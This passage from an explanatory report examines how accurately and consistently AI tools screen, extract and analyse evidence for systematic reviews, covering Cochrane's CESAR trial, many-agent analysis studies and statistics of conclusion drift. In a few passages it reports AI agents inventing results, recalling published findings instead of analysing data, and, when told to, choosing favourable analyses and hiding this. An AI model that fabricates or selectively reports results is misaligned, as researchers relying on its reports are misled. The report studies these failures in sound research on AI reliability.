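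### Twelve Cochrane reviews, repeated and updated

In the fourth phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analyses of the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library. It processed 146,276 citations, which Cao reports took two days. Two people then checked every discrepancy before the team ran the meta-analyses, so the final estimates reflect both the AI's work and the human checks.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. In a set of 12 reviews, that range suggests that nine lost no study and three lost at least one. The original reviews had only about five studies each, so losing one could remove a fifth of the evidence.

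It also found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. In the new meta-analyses, two results became statistically significant and one lost significance. Three changes in 12 reviews is the same rate as the 4 in 16 that Ford and colleagues found when they corrected reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome.

These changes don't all count as drift, because an update also adds studies that nobody could have included the first time. The totals of 114 and 64 combine newer studies with older ones that the original teams missed or judged ineligible. Some of the increase probably came from older studies, because an earlier version of the abstract, which Price reposted in June 2025, gives a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had "likely missed". But the three changes in significance could have come from either the newer or the older studies.

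A team that repeats a review can separate the two by calculating the pooled estimate twice, first with only the studies available at the time of the original search and then with all of them. Suppose an AI adds four trials to the ten in the walking review, and all 14 are the same size. Two are older trials that the original team excluded, and both found no effect. Adding them lowers the pooled reduction from 3.0 to 2.5 mmHg, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7. The other two are new, and blood pressure rose by 3 mmHg in each. With all 14 trials, the reduction is 1.7 mmHg, and the interval runs from a reduction of 3.7 to an increase of 0.3.

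The result is no longer significant, but different judgments moved the estimate by only 0.5 mmHg. The rest of the change came from the new trials. Someone who compared only the first and last estimates would blame the AI for a change that any competent update would have produced.

If Cochrane's reviewers overlooked eligible studies, as the fourth phase suggests, the reviewers who produced the five reviews used to test screening in the first phase probably did too. In that case, otto-SR's sensitivity of 96.7% means that it found nearly all the studies those reviewers had found, but not necessarily nearly all the eligible ones.

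### Weaker results on appraisal and extraction

AI has done less well in other tests, partly because of what it was asked to do. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared RoB 2 ratings by ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the ratings in Cochrane reviews. Agreement was fair to moderate. The model correctly identified 99% of low-risk studies but only 53% of high-risk ones. Missing a high-risk trial always means trusting it too much, so these errors would not cancel out across a review. Some of the mismatches may be defensible, because the test used the Cochrane ratings as its standard without adjudication.

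In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on three steps of one review. The models, whose weights anyone can download, came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss families. The review covered computational methods for automating reviews, and its search returned 42,981 records.

AI models screened records well when given careful instructions. Stating the inclusion criteria explicitly and asking for reasons to exclude a record raised the average screening score by 28.8%. Combining several models' votes on each record then identified every relevant record in the test set and cut the number people had to read by about 90%.

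That perfect score is less certain than it seems. The test set came from a batch with only 52 relevant records, and a system that misses 5% of relevant records would still find all 52 about 7% of the time (0.95⁵²). Zabaleta and Lin also chose this combination because it did well on the same test set.

Their later audit gives a better estimate of sensitivity. After applying the combination to another 40,981 records, they checked 500 of the 36,816 it had rejected and found two relevant ones. At that rate, it missed about 147 relevant records. It found 1,767, so its sensitivity was about 92%. Because this estimate relies on only two missed records, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

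How accurately the models extracted information depended heavily on the question. The best models gave the right publication year for 97% of papers. When models labeled the computational approach a paper used, the best overlap with the researchers' labels was only 0.37, where 1 means identical sets. When a question called for free text, the best models recovered 30% of the evaluation results that researchers had noted and 25% of the limitations. Some models were usually correct in what they extracted but left out most of the evidence, and a reader who checked only the extracted statements would not notice the omissions.

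Errors also accumulated across fields. When Llama 3.3-70B carried out all the steps on 1,000 papers, 33 reached the extraction step, and 4 of those (12%) were correct in every field. A rate this low can occur even when the scores for single fields are higher. If six fields each had an independent 70% chance of being correct, all six would be correct about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

The low scores partly reflect categories that competent people would apply differently. When the researchers relabelled 250 screening records two to three months later, they made the same decision on 99.6%. They did not measure whether another team would have agreed with them, and the extraction categories leave much more room for interpretation than the screening decisions. Numbers from a clinical trial, such as deaths in each group, should be easier to extract than a paper's limitations, so these results don't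 contradict otto-SR's 93.1%.

### Tests that start from the question

An AI that does each step of a review well may still do badly when it has to produce the whole review. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the questions of 86 published reviews from the Nature group of journals and a collection of 140,585 article records. Each system had to find the evidence, decide what to include and write a report. The researchers compared the articles listed in each report with those in the published review.

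The best search method put 91.7% of the right articles among its first 200 results, but the models' final reports listed only about half of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed 51.2%, GLM-5.1 listed 51.0% and GPT-5.4 listed 48.4%. All three still made the right decision on about 95% of the articles they saw, because most of those were irrelevant.

Better searching did not help much. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the articles that the published review had included, and it still listed only 48.0% of them. It may have omitted some because it was writing a report in a single step rather than compiling a full list, but a version that first screened each article separately did no better. That version found 79.3% of the right articles and accepted about half of those, leaving 39.3%.

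These systems mostly worked from titles and abstracts, but some eligibility decisions require the full text. One of the hardest reviews was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, which article titles seldom mention. Xie and colleagues also note that nobody can check whether the models had the advantage of seeing the published reviews in training.

Human teams don't reproduce one another's lists either. Assuming the two reviews in each of Useem and colleagues' matched pairs were about the same size, each contained roughly 55% of the other's trials. That is close to the AI systems' figure, but the human teams wrote their own criteria and often searched in different years. The three models were given the published criteria, so listing half of the articles is a poor result.

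The reports' conclusions also often differed from the published ones. Xie and colleagues classed each published conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems matched this label for 51% to 62% of the reviews. More complete evidence did not reliably improve the match. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the search method that led to the most complete list matched less often (51.2%) than the one that led to the least complete list (59.3%).

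These models date from 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Until someone tests those in the same way, high scores on individual steps are not enough reason to let an AI run a review from question to conclusion.

### Different runs and different models

A model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. A temperature of zero removes most of the variation, but small rounding differences and the way computers split up the work can still change an answer.

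In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) measured how closely 12 models matched expert judgments. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta's Llama family, and most were released between 2023 and 2025. Each model screened 518 papers from two software engineering reviews five times at temperature zero. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy between runs was usually less than 1 percentage point, and the largest was 3.6 points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first review.

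Differences between models were far larger. On the second review, average accuracy ranged from 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 84% for GPT-4.1. A model's accuracy on one review was also a weak predictor of its accuracy on the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 70% on the first review to 83% on the second, while Llama 4 Scout fell from 80% to 68%.

| Model | First review | Second review | Largest standard deviation between runs |
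|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 83% | 2.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 84% | 0.7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 68% | 0.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 83% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 37% | 3.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 68% | 0 |

Llama 3.2 3B had the same accuracy in every run but was among the least accurate models on both reviews. Two runs can have equal accuracy but reject different papers, so a team should save each paper's decision as well as the overall accuracy.

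Newer models still miss relevant studies. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had GPT-5 and a specialised screening program rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. Both gave some of Cochrane's included studies too low a rank, and Sung and colleagues concluded that people still need to read every abstract.

A modest difference between models can matter in a small review. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews with 20 to 70 eligible studies each. At the abstract stage, Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, depending on the review, and Qwen 2.5 found 77% to 89%. In a review with 20 eligible studies, a model that finds 90% of them misses two, and one that finds 80% misses four.

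The most direct evidence that switching models can change a study's conclusion comes from social science, where researchers often use AI to label large numbers of texts, for example by political topic, and then test a hypothesis on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half.

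More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but even highly accurate models led to some. The risk was greatest for results close to the significance threshold, as it is when people repeat a review. A researcher could also make almost any result look significant by trying a few models and rewording the prompt. The figure of one in three does not apply to a review of ten trials, which uses far fewer labels than these studies did. A review team should still choose its model and prompt before it sees how they affect the pooled estimate.

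### CESAR, Cochrane's trial of AI tools

Most of these tests used finished reviews, where the AI's mistakes had no consequences and nobody was working to a deadline. In a study called the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods (CESAR), Cochrane is now testing tools in reviews that its authors are updating anyway. The study's design comes from the platform trials that researchers used to test several COVID-19 treatments at once against a shared control group.

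Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, partly for how well they followed RAISE, a set of principles for responsible AI use in reviews. Cochrane says the choice is not an endorsement, and it has five more tools in reserve. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner describes a plan to study the tools in 10 to 15 review updates over six to eight months. Researchers will assign the tools at random and compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

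In CESAR, researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the AI finds the same studies each time. They will also sort errors by their likely consequences and trace their effects on meta-analyses and certainty ratings. A "major" error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected.

The researchers drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is below 95%. They would keep a tool that finds 45 of 50 eligible studies, because its true sensitivity could still be above 95%. They would drop one that finds 180 of 200. Its sensitivity is also 90%, but the larger sample gives a narrower interval, which ends below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, and the researchers also drop a tool if major errors exceed about 3%.

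The screening limits come from a survey of what users expect, so they don't show whether a tool is as good as the people it would replace. Compared with the volunteers in Gartlehner's earlier trial, an AI with 90% sensitivity might be a reasonable substitute for one of two screeners but a poor one for both. CESAR's human-only group should make that comparison possible, although the reviews are a convenience sample and the planned analyses are exploratory.

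The work also involves a conflict of interest. Gartlehner, who leads it, discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either tool. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that a Cochrane journal invited Nested Knowledge's founder to describe the company's software, published the article and withdrew it a few months later over conflicts of interest.

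Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. In *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews*, its editor-in-chief describes the current tools as "far from ready for mainstream adoption". Cochrane's authors may already use AI if they can show that it does not compromise their methods, so for now each team has to measure how well a tool works on its own review.

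## How much conclusions vary when AI agents choose the analysis

A high score for matching experts doesn't show how much an AI's conclusion would change if someone ran it again, switched models or reworded the request. Researchers have started to measure this with many-analysts projects in which AI agents each carry out a whole data analysis and make their own choices. These projects cost far less than the human ones they imitate, and they let researchers change only the model or only the instructions, which isn't possible with human teams.

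All the main studies analyse primary data, such as records of football matches, survey answers or share trades. None of their agents searched for trials, screened them or pooled published results, so the findings apply to systematic reviews only indirectly.

### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three questions

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test. The first was the red-card data that Silberzahn's 29 human teams had analysed. The second came from a randomized trial of AI tools for programmers, and the hypothesis was that the tools slow programmers down. The third came from a long-running American election survey, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology.

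The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate so that the agents would all answer the same question. For the red-card data, this quantity was the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. The agents decided everything else, including which records to drop, which control variables to use and which statistical model to fit. The agents ran on four language models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3.

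In early runs, some agents invented their results, and others recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI read the full transcript of every run and check the reported numbers against the calculations. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

The estimates that passed the audit still varied widely. For the television question, they ranged from negative to positive. The agents had used different numbers of control variables, different regression methods and different ways of combining election years. The audit may also have missed some poor work, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was one of the four models under test and could have overlooked mistakes that it tends to make itself.

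Agents can still reach different conclusions when the model, data and instructions are the same. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) ran agents three times on identical simulated data. Two runs came to different yes-or-no conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on which of three recent models the agents used.

Detailed instructions can reduce the spread. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card project and let them depart from it when they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. A detailed review protocol would probably have a similar effect, but the agents would be agreeing on one team's choices, which other experts might not share.

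### How instructions change the answer

Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents five different attitudes towards the hypothesis.

| Attitude | Instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | Analyse the data rigorously | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | Expect the data to confirm the hypothesis, but stay transparent | 22% |
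| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely for the most supportive defensible analysis and make it the main result | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do the same at any cost, and don't mention it in the report | 57% |

Strongly confirmation-seeking agents judged the hypothesis supported more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Sceptical and enthusiastic agents differed much less, so a mild difference in stated belief had far less effect than a request to look for support.

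A stated belief may matter more when an agent sees many results before it picks one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent run ten rounds of ten analyses and then choose one of the 100 to report. The agents held opposite beliefs about the question, but the researchers asked them all to be rigorous and didn't ask any of them to find a particular result. On the immigration data from Breznau's project, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they saw their results and decided what to try next, and it grew further when they chose which analysis to report.

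*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration data and found almost no effect of a stated belief. The study ran two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Its results may differ from Miao's because its agents reported all the models they had fitted, whereas Miao's agents had to pick one.

When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs in which Claude Code declared it supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. Most of these runs had no written rule for what would count as support, so the agent was free to interpret similar numbers more favourably. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A review team can guard against such reinterpretation by writing down, before the AI starts, which results would lead to which conclusion.

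### Picking the answer one wants

A user can exploit the spread without steering the agent, by running it many times, publishing a report that supports their view and deleting the rest. With neutral instructions, 10% of the Claude Code runs supported the immigration hypothesis. If runs are independent, someone who runs the agent 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report (1 − 0.9²⁰). A run in Miao's study cost about $1.68, so 20 would cost about $34.

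Readers would have trouble noticing that an agent had chosen its analysis from 100. Of the 160 reports from Miao's agents, 86% passed a review by another AI. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of them at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. These reviewers saw a summary of each method, about as much as a published paper gives, so they could tell whether an analysis was acceptable but not how the agent had chosen it.

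The walking review offers the same opportunity on a small scale, because the significance of its result depends on whether the analysis includes the trial that recruited people from the age of 58.

Ordinary significance tests make no allowance for this kind of search. *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a correction that replays the agent's search to learn how it selects results, which works only if the agent selects in a stable way. Miao and colleagues suggest measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data. They call this the m-value:

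m = 2 × the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as far out on the same side

Suppose agents run 1,000 acceptable analyses and 12 of them find a benefit at least as large as the reported one. The m-value is then 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024. A P value takes the analysis as fixed, while an m-value measures how extreme the chosen analysis's result is compared with the results of the others. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues built a comparison set of 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of that set's distribution.

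A low m-value is a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated or made a mistake. An unusual analysis can be the best one, especially if most of the others share a flaw. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents tried.

### 150 agents and six market hypotheses

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design of Menkveld's finance project with 150 AI agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents received about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent estimated how six features of the market had changed per year from 2015 to 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

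The agents disagreed most about trading volume, where the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a fall of 4.6%. Every estimate was statistically significant, and both answers can be right, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if the price goes up. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points.

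When a single choice divides the results like this, people can find it and decide which version of the question they meant. That isn't always possible, because for three of the six hypotheses, the most influential choice explained only 14% to 21% of the variation.

Agents running on the same model also tended to choose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next. Every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price movements over shorter and longer periods. Gao and Xiao then ran 35 agents on OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The spread for volume fell from 10.7 points to 1.7, so someone who had used only those agents would have thought the answer nearly settled.

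Criticism from other AIs did not bring the agents' estimates closer together. Each agent revised its work after receiving written comments from two AI reviewers, and 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away.

Next, every agent read the five top-rated reports. Where agents converged on a type of measure, the spread within that type fell by 80% to 99%, largely because they copied the reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. There is no obvious analytical reason for so many agents to switch in both directions. The total spread, across all types of measure, shrank for some hypotheses and grew for others.

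Human teams' results in Menkveld's project also moved closer together after the teams read the best-rated papers, so copying isn't unique to AI. But agents that have seen each other's answers no longer provide independent evidence, so their agreement does little to show that they are right.

### When agents agree and experts would not

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data. In the human project, 58% of teams calculated relative changes instead, which no agent tried. The task's wording may have encouraged the agents' choice, since it asked for an average change per year. Still, nobody could have learned from the agents' results that most human teams would work differently.

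Other evidence on narrowness is mixed. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex's methods were about as varied as those of human teams, and Claude Code fitted nearly three times as many models as either Codex or the human teams. No agent's model exactly matched any human team's. But both agents varied less in which countries they included. Only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of human teams. An agent can therefore produce dozens of different analyses that all make the same choice where experts would disagree.

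Suppose a team runs one model 20 times on the walking review, and every run includes the trial that recruited people from the age of 58. All 20 runs may report a significant reduction of about 3.0 mmHg. If 40% of experts would have excluded that trial, 40% of expert reviews would have found no significant effect, and another 100 runs of the same model wouldn't reveal that disagreement. Using several models helps because they tend to make different choices, but they may also overlook the same options. A safer approach is for people to list the judgment calls themselves before they look at what the AI did.

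Agreement between agents can also be a good sign, because some findings hold up under any sensible analysis. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), two AI agents wrote independent reports on the questions addressed in published papers. An AI judge found that none of the 39 comparable reports contradicted the original paper's central conclusion. This is only partly reassuring, because the judge ran on the same model that had written about half of the reports, and some of the papers may have been in the agents' training data.

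### Listing the choices before running them

Many of the 150 agents repeated each other's analyses, and they still missed an approach that most human teams had used. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a method in which agents list the possible choices once and then run the combinations systematically. They call it agentic multiverse analysis. It starts from a published paper and its data:

1. One agent recalculates the published result. The work stops if the numbers don't match.
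2. Another agent lists the plausible options for every choice, without judging them. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses the significance test, before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. An agent writes and runs the code for the selected combinations.
5. A different agent checks the code and sends it back if it contains a serious error.
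6. Two more agents look up what the paper's authors wrote about the most influential choices and write the report.

People choose the papers, confirm which published result to test and read the final reports. No agent checks its own work. This separation seems worthwhile, because the code reviewers found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test, and the procedure's results would have looked plausible. The median cost was $56 per paper.

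Gao and Xiao tested the method on ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates. The agents reproduced all ten published results. Gao and Xiao then calculated the share of alternative estimates that were statistically significant and had the same direction as the published one. For the papers' main results, this share ranged from 0% to 78%.

The direction of the estimates was much more stable than their statistical significance. In six of the ten papers, more than 90% of the estimates had the same direction as the main published result. In one of those six, 95% of the estimates kept the published direction but only 3% stayed significant, mainly because the agents used a stricter test than the original analysis. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these figures don't show how often published results are fragile.

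The share of estimates that support a finding is also not the probability that the finding is true. For one paper, 91 of 192 estimates (47%) supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment began, so something other than the treatment probably produced the result.

A different company's model then repeated the procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On one of the other four, the two models agreed about the direction of nearly all the estimates but chose different significance tests. The share of supportive estimates was 78% with one test and 0% with the other. On another paper, the second model never listed a control for trends that already differed between the groups. That omission raised the share from 10% to 46%, making the finding look more robust than it was.

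Anyone who uses such a method should therefore treat the list of options as itself a judgment. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers more than 300 papers, but the researchers ran the process only once on each and acknowledge that different agents might have produced different lists and ratings.

### Choices that a fixed list misses

Another approach is to let agents work freely and then identify the decisions they made. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) did this with 204 of Bertran's red-card analyses and the work of 19 human teams. Their software uses language models to find each decision in the analysts' code and group equivalent decisions. It treats two decisions as alternative options for the same choice if one competent analyst could not make both in the same analysis.

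The software found 317 choices, with 777 options in total. Most choices came up rarely. Only 17 both arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially.

Bertran and colleagues had used a fixed list of categories to sort the agents' decisions, but about a third of 1,120 decisions did not fit it. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in the list. Some easily overlooked choices, such as how an agent handled players with no skin-tone rating, were linked to whether it judged the hypothesis supported. These links don't prove that the choices changed the verdict, because agents that differed on one choice often differed on others too.

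The written reports did not fully describe what the analysts had done. From the text alone, the software recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. It classed 7% to 9% of decisions as completely unmentioned, although that rate roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the reports. Someone who supervises an AI-run review should therefore keep its code and a record of each decision. For data extraction, the record should show which number the AI took from each trial and which other eligible numbers it did not use.

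The figure of 317 is uncertain, because the total varied from about 281 to 317 when Balaji and colleagues repeated the final grouping on identical input. The variation came mostly from rare choices. But all 40 choices that had come up in more than ten analyses reappeared when the researchers rebuilt the list from scratch.

### No one has yet given many agents the same review

No published study appears to have given many independent AI agents the same review question and measured how far apart their pooled estimates were. Such a study is now feasible because systems like the one in *AutoSynthesis* (2026) carry out a meta-analysis from start to finish. Xie and colleagues gave several systems the same review questions, but scored each system against the published review. Cochrane plans to run each automated task ten times in its CESAR study, which should fill part of the gap. *Large language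 models are comparable with commonly used statistical software*, a test of GPT-5.1 on two orthopaedic meta-analyses, lists repeatability across runs as an open question.

There is some evidence on how much single steps vary. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice on the same 1,131 records with the same instructions. The two runs kept nearly the same number of the 316 eligible records (261 and 262), but they disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones.

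The two runs also shared most of their misses. Both missed the same 40 eligible records, compared with about 9 (55 × 54/316) expected if their misses had been independent. Running the same model again recovered some missed studies, but it was a poor substitute for a second reader who tends to miss different ones.

Data extraction is similarly unstable for the numbers that go into the pooled estimate. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that repeated runs agreed well on background facts about each study but much less on these outcome data. The researchers suspect that multiple time points, subgroups and complicated tables made the outcome data harder to extract. They tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so newer ones may be more consistent.

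Conclusions could vary less across whole AI-run reviews than in the studies of primary data if the agents start from extracted numbers, and more if they start only from the question.

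## Calculating how far a conclusion can drift

Until someone gives the same review to many teams or many AI agents, a review team has to calculate the likely drift. For this it needs agreement rates, which measure how often experts would answer each judgment call differently, and an estimate of how much each different answer would move the result.

### Why multiplying agreement rates misleads

Suppose a review contains 20 judgment calls, and 80% of experts would give the majority answer on each. If the calls are independent, the chance that one expert gives the majority answer on all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. An expert can disagree with some of these answers and still reach the same conclusion, so this figure doesn't mean that 99% of experts would reject the conclusion of an AI that always gives the majority answer.

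But the 1% is the chance that an expert makes every call as the majority would, and different calls often lead to the same conclusion. Suppose 19 of the 20 calls hardly affect the pooled estimate, and the other decides whether it is statistically significant. About 99% of experts would disagree with the majority on at least one call, but only 20% would reach a different conclusion. When a second team repeated ten published reviews, it disagreed with the original reviewers about 13 articles and 19 extracted results, but only one of the ten pooled results changed in statistical significance.

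The multiplication also assumes that an expert's answers are independent, so that siding with the majority on one call doesn't change the chance of doing so on the next. But experts have consistent tendencies, and someone who is strict about age limits may well be strict about missing data too. With 80% agreement on each call, the share of experts who side with the majority on all 20 could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if the same experts formed the majority every time, and 0% if a different fifth of them dissented on each of the first five calls.

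### One trial in or out

An invented review pools ten equally weighted trials, with effects measured in standard deviations and positive numbers meaning a benefit. Each trial has a standard error of 0.20, so the pooled standard error is 0.20/√10, or 0.063. The pooled estimate is 0.14, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.26. On the blood pressure scale of the walking trials, 0.14 would be a reduction of about 2 mmHg.

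Experts disagree about whether one of the ten trials, which found an effect of 0.45, is eligible. Excluding it leaves nine trials with an average effect of (10 × 0.14 − 0.45)/9, or 0.11, and an interval from −0.03 to 0.24. This single screening decision removes statistical significance, although it moves the estimate by only 0.03, about half a standard error.

Removing an equally weighted trial shifts the pooled estimate by the difference between that trial's effect and the original estimate, divided by the number of trials left. Here the shift is 0.31/9, or about 0.03. If the disputed trial had found 0.15 instead, excluding it would have left the estimate at 0.14 and the result significant. A team can calculate this for each disputed trial in a few minutes, and will often find that only one or two of the disputes could change the conclusion.

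### Choices that shift many trials

An extraction choice usually changes a trial's estimated effect without removing the trial from the analysis. The typical size of this change is s, the standard deviation of one trial's estimated effect across the choices that experts would make.

The variance of a two-way choice is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who choose one of the options. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* to measure disagreement between people who label texts. Suppose a trial reports two usable readings whose effects differ by 0.25, and 80% of experts would choose the same one. Then s is 0.25 × √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.10.

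How much of that spread reaches the pooled estimate depends on r, the correlation between the shifts in different trials. If r is 0, the shift in one trial gives no clue to the shift in another. If r is 1, all the trials move together by the same amount. With k equally weighted trials:

added variance = s² × ((1 − r)/k + r)

The pooled estimate is the average of k effects, so its shift is the average of k shifts. The variance of that average is the sum of all the shifts' variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances, each equal to s². Each shift also has a covariance with each of the k − 1 others, which gives k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s². Dividing the total by k² and rearranging gives the formula.

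The term (1 − r)/k comes from independent errors, which vary from trial to trial and partly cancel. It shrinks as a review gains trials. The term r comes from shared errors, which push many trials the same way, and it does not shrink at all. ("Error" here covers any departure from the experts' average, including a defensible one.)

The combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squares of the added spread and the sampling error. The table gives this for the ten-trial review with s = 0.10, assuming 0.14 is the experts' average result.

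| Correlation r | Added standard deviation | Combined with sampling error of 0.063 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.37 |

When r is 0, the interval only just excludes zero, and raising r to 0.02 would be enough to make it include zero. More trials help much only if the choices are unrelated. In a review of 100 such trials, the added standard deviation would fall from 0.03 to 0.01 when r is 0, but only from 0.074 to 0.071 when r is 0.5.

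Errors cancel less when trials have unequal weights. The sum of the squared weights then replaces 1/k in the formula, where the weights add up to 1. If one of ten trials carries half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, independent errors average out only as well as they would across 3.6 equally weighted trials.

Shared errors are also hard to notice. A random-effects analysis estimates how much the trials' results differ from one another, and independent errors increase those differences. An error that shifts every result by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged, so the usual measures of inconsistency between trials can't detect it.

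### One habit applied to every trial

If the benefit fades with time, an AI that takes the last reading from all ten trials records a smaller effect for every trial. This is similar to having an r near 1, which adds a standard deviation of 0.10 to the pooled estimate.

Now suppose five experts extract two trials each, and each expert has a habit unrelated to the others'. The pooled shift is then the average of five independent shifts, with a standard deviation of 0.10/√5, or 0.045. In the formula, r is about 0.11, because only 5 of the 45 possible pairs of trials share an expert. If the five had trained in the same unit, their habits would probably be more alike and r would be higher.

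A single expert who extracts all ten trials may be nearly as consistent as an AI, and a written protocol can make a whole team just as consistent. The possible drift depends on how many separate habits go into the pooled estimate. An AI can also spread the problem across reviews, since teams that use the same model may all inherit the same habit.

A consistent habit doesn't always produce an r near 1. Late readings might show a smaller benefit in some trials and a larger one in others, and the shifts would then partly cancel. A team can check this by listing both readings for each trial and seeing whether the differences all have the same sign.

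Leave-one-out analysis, the standard test of robustness, misses errors that all the trials share. It repeats the meta-analysis without each trial in turn, so it would pick out the trial with an effect of 0.45. But if a habit has lowered every trial's effect by 0.10, the remaining nine are still 0.10 too low whichever trial is left out. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an AI system that conducts whole reviews, including leave-one-out analysis and automatic checks for numbers outside a plausible range. In this system, a language model extracts the data without the second independent extractor that reporting guidelines recommend. Neither check would catch a plausible number that the model had chosen by the same rule every time.

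Some evidence suggests that AI extraction errors do not simply average out. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* by repeating a published meta-analysis on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in the same field. The original analysis found that crop mixtures use land more efficiently when the two growing periods overlap less. Six open-weight models re-extracted the data from 90 of the papers, and Lu and colleagues fitted the original statistical model to each extracted dataset.

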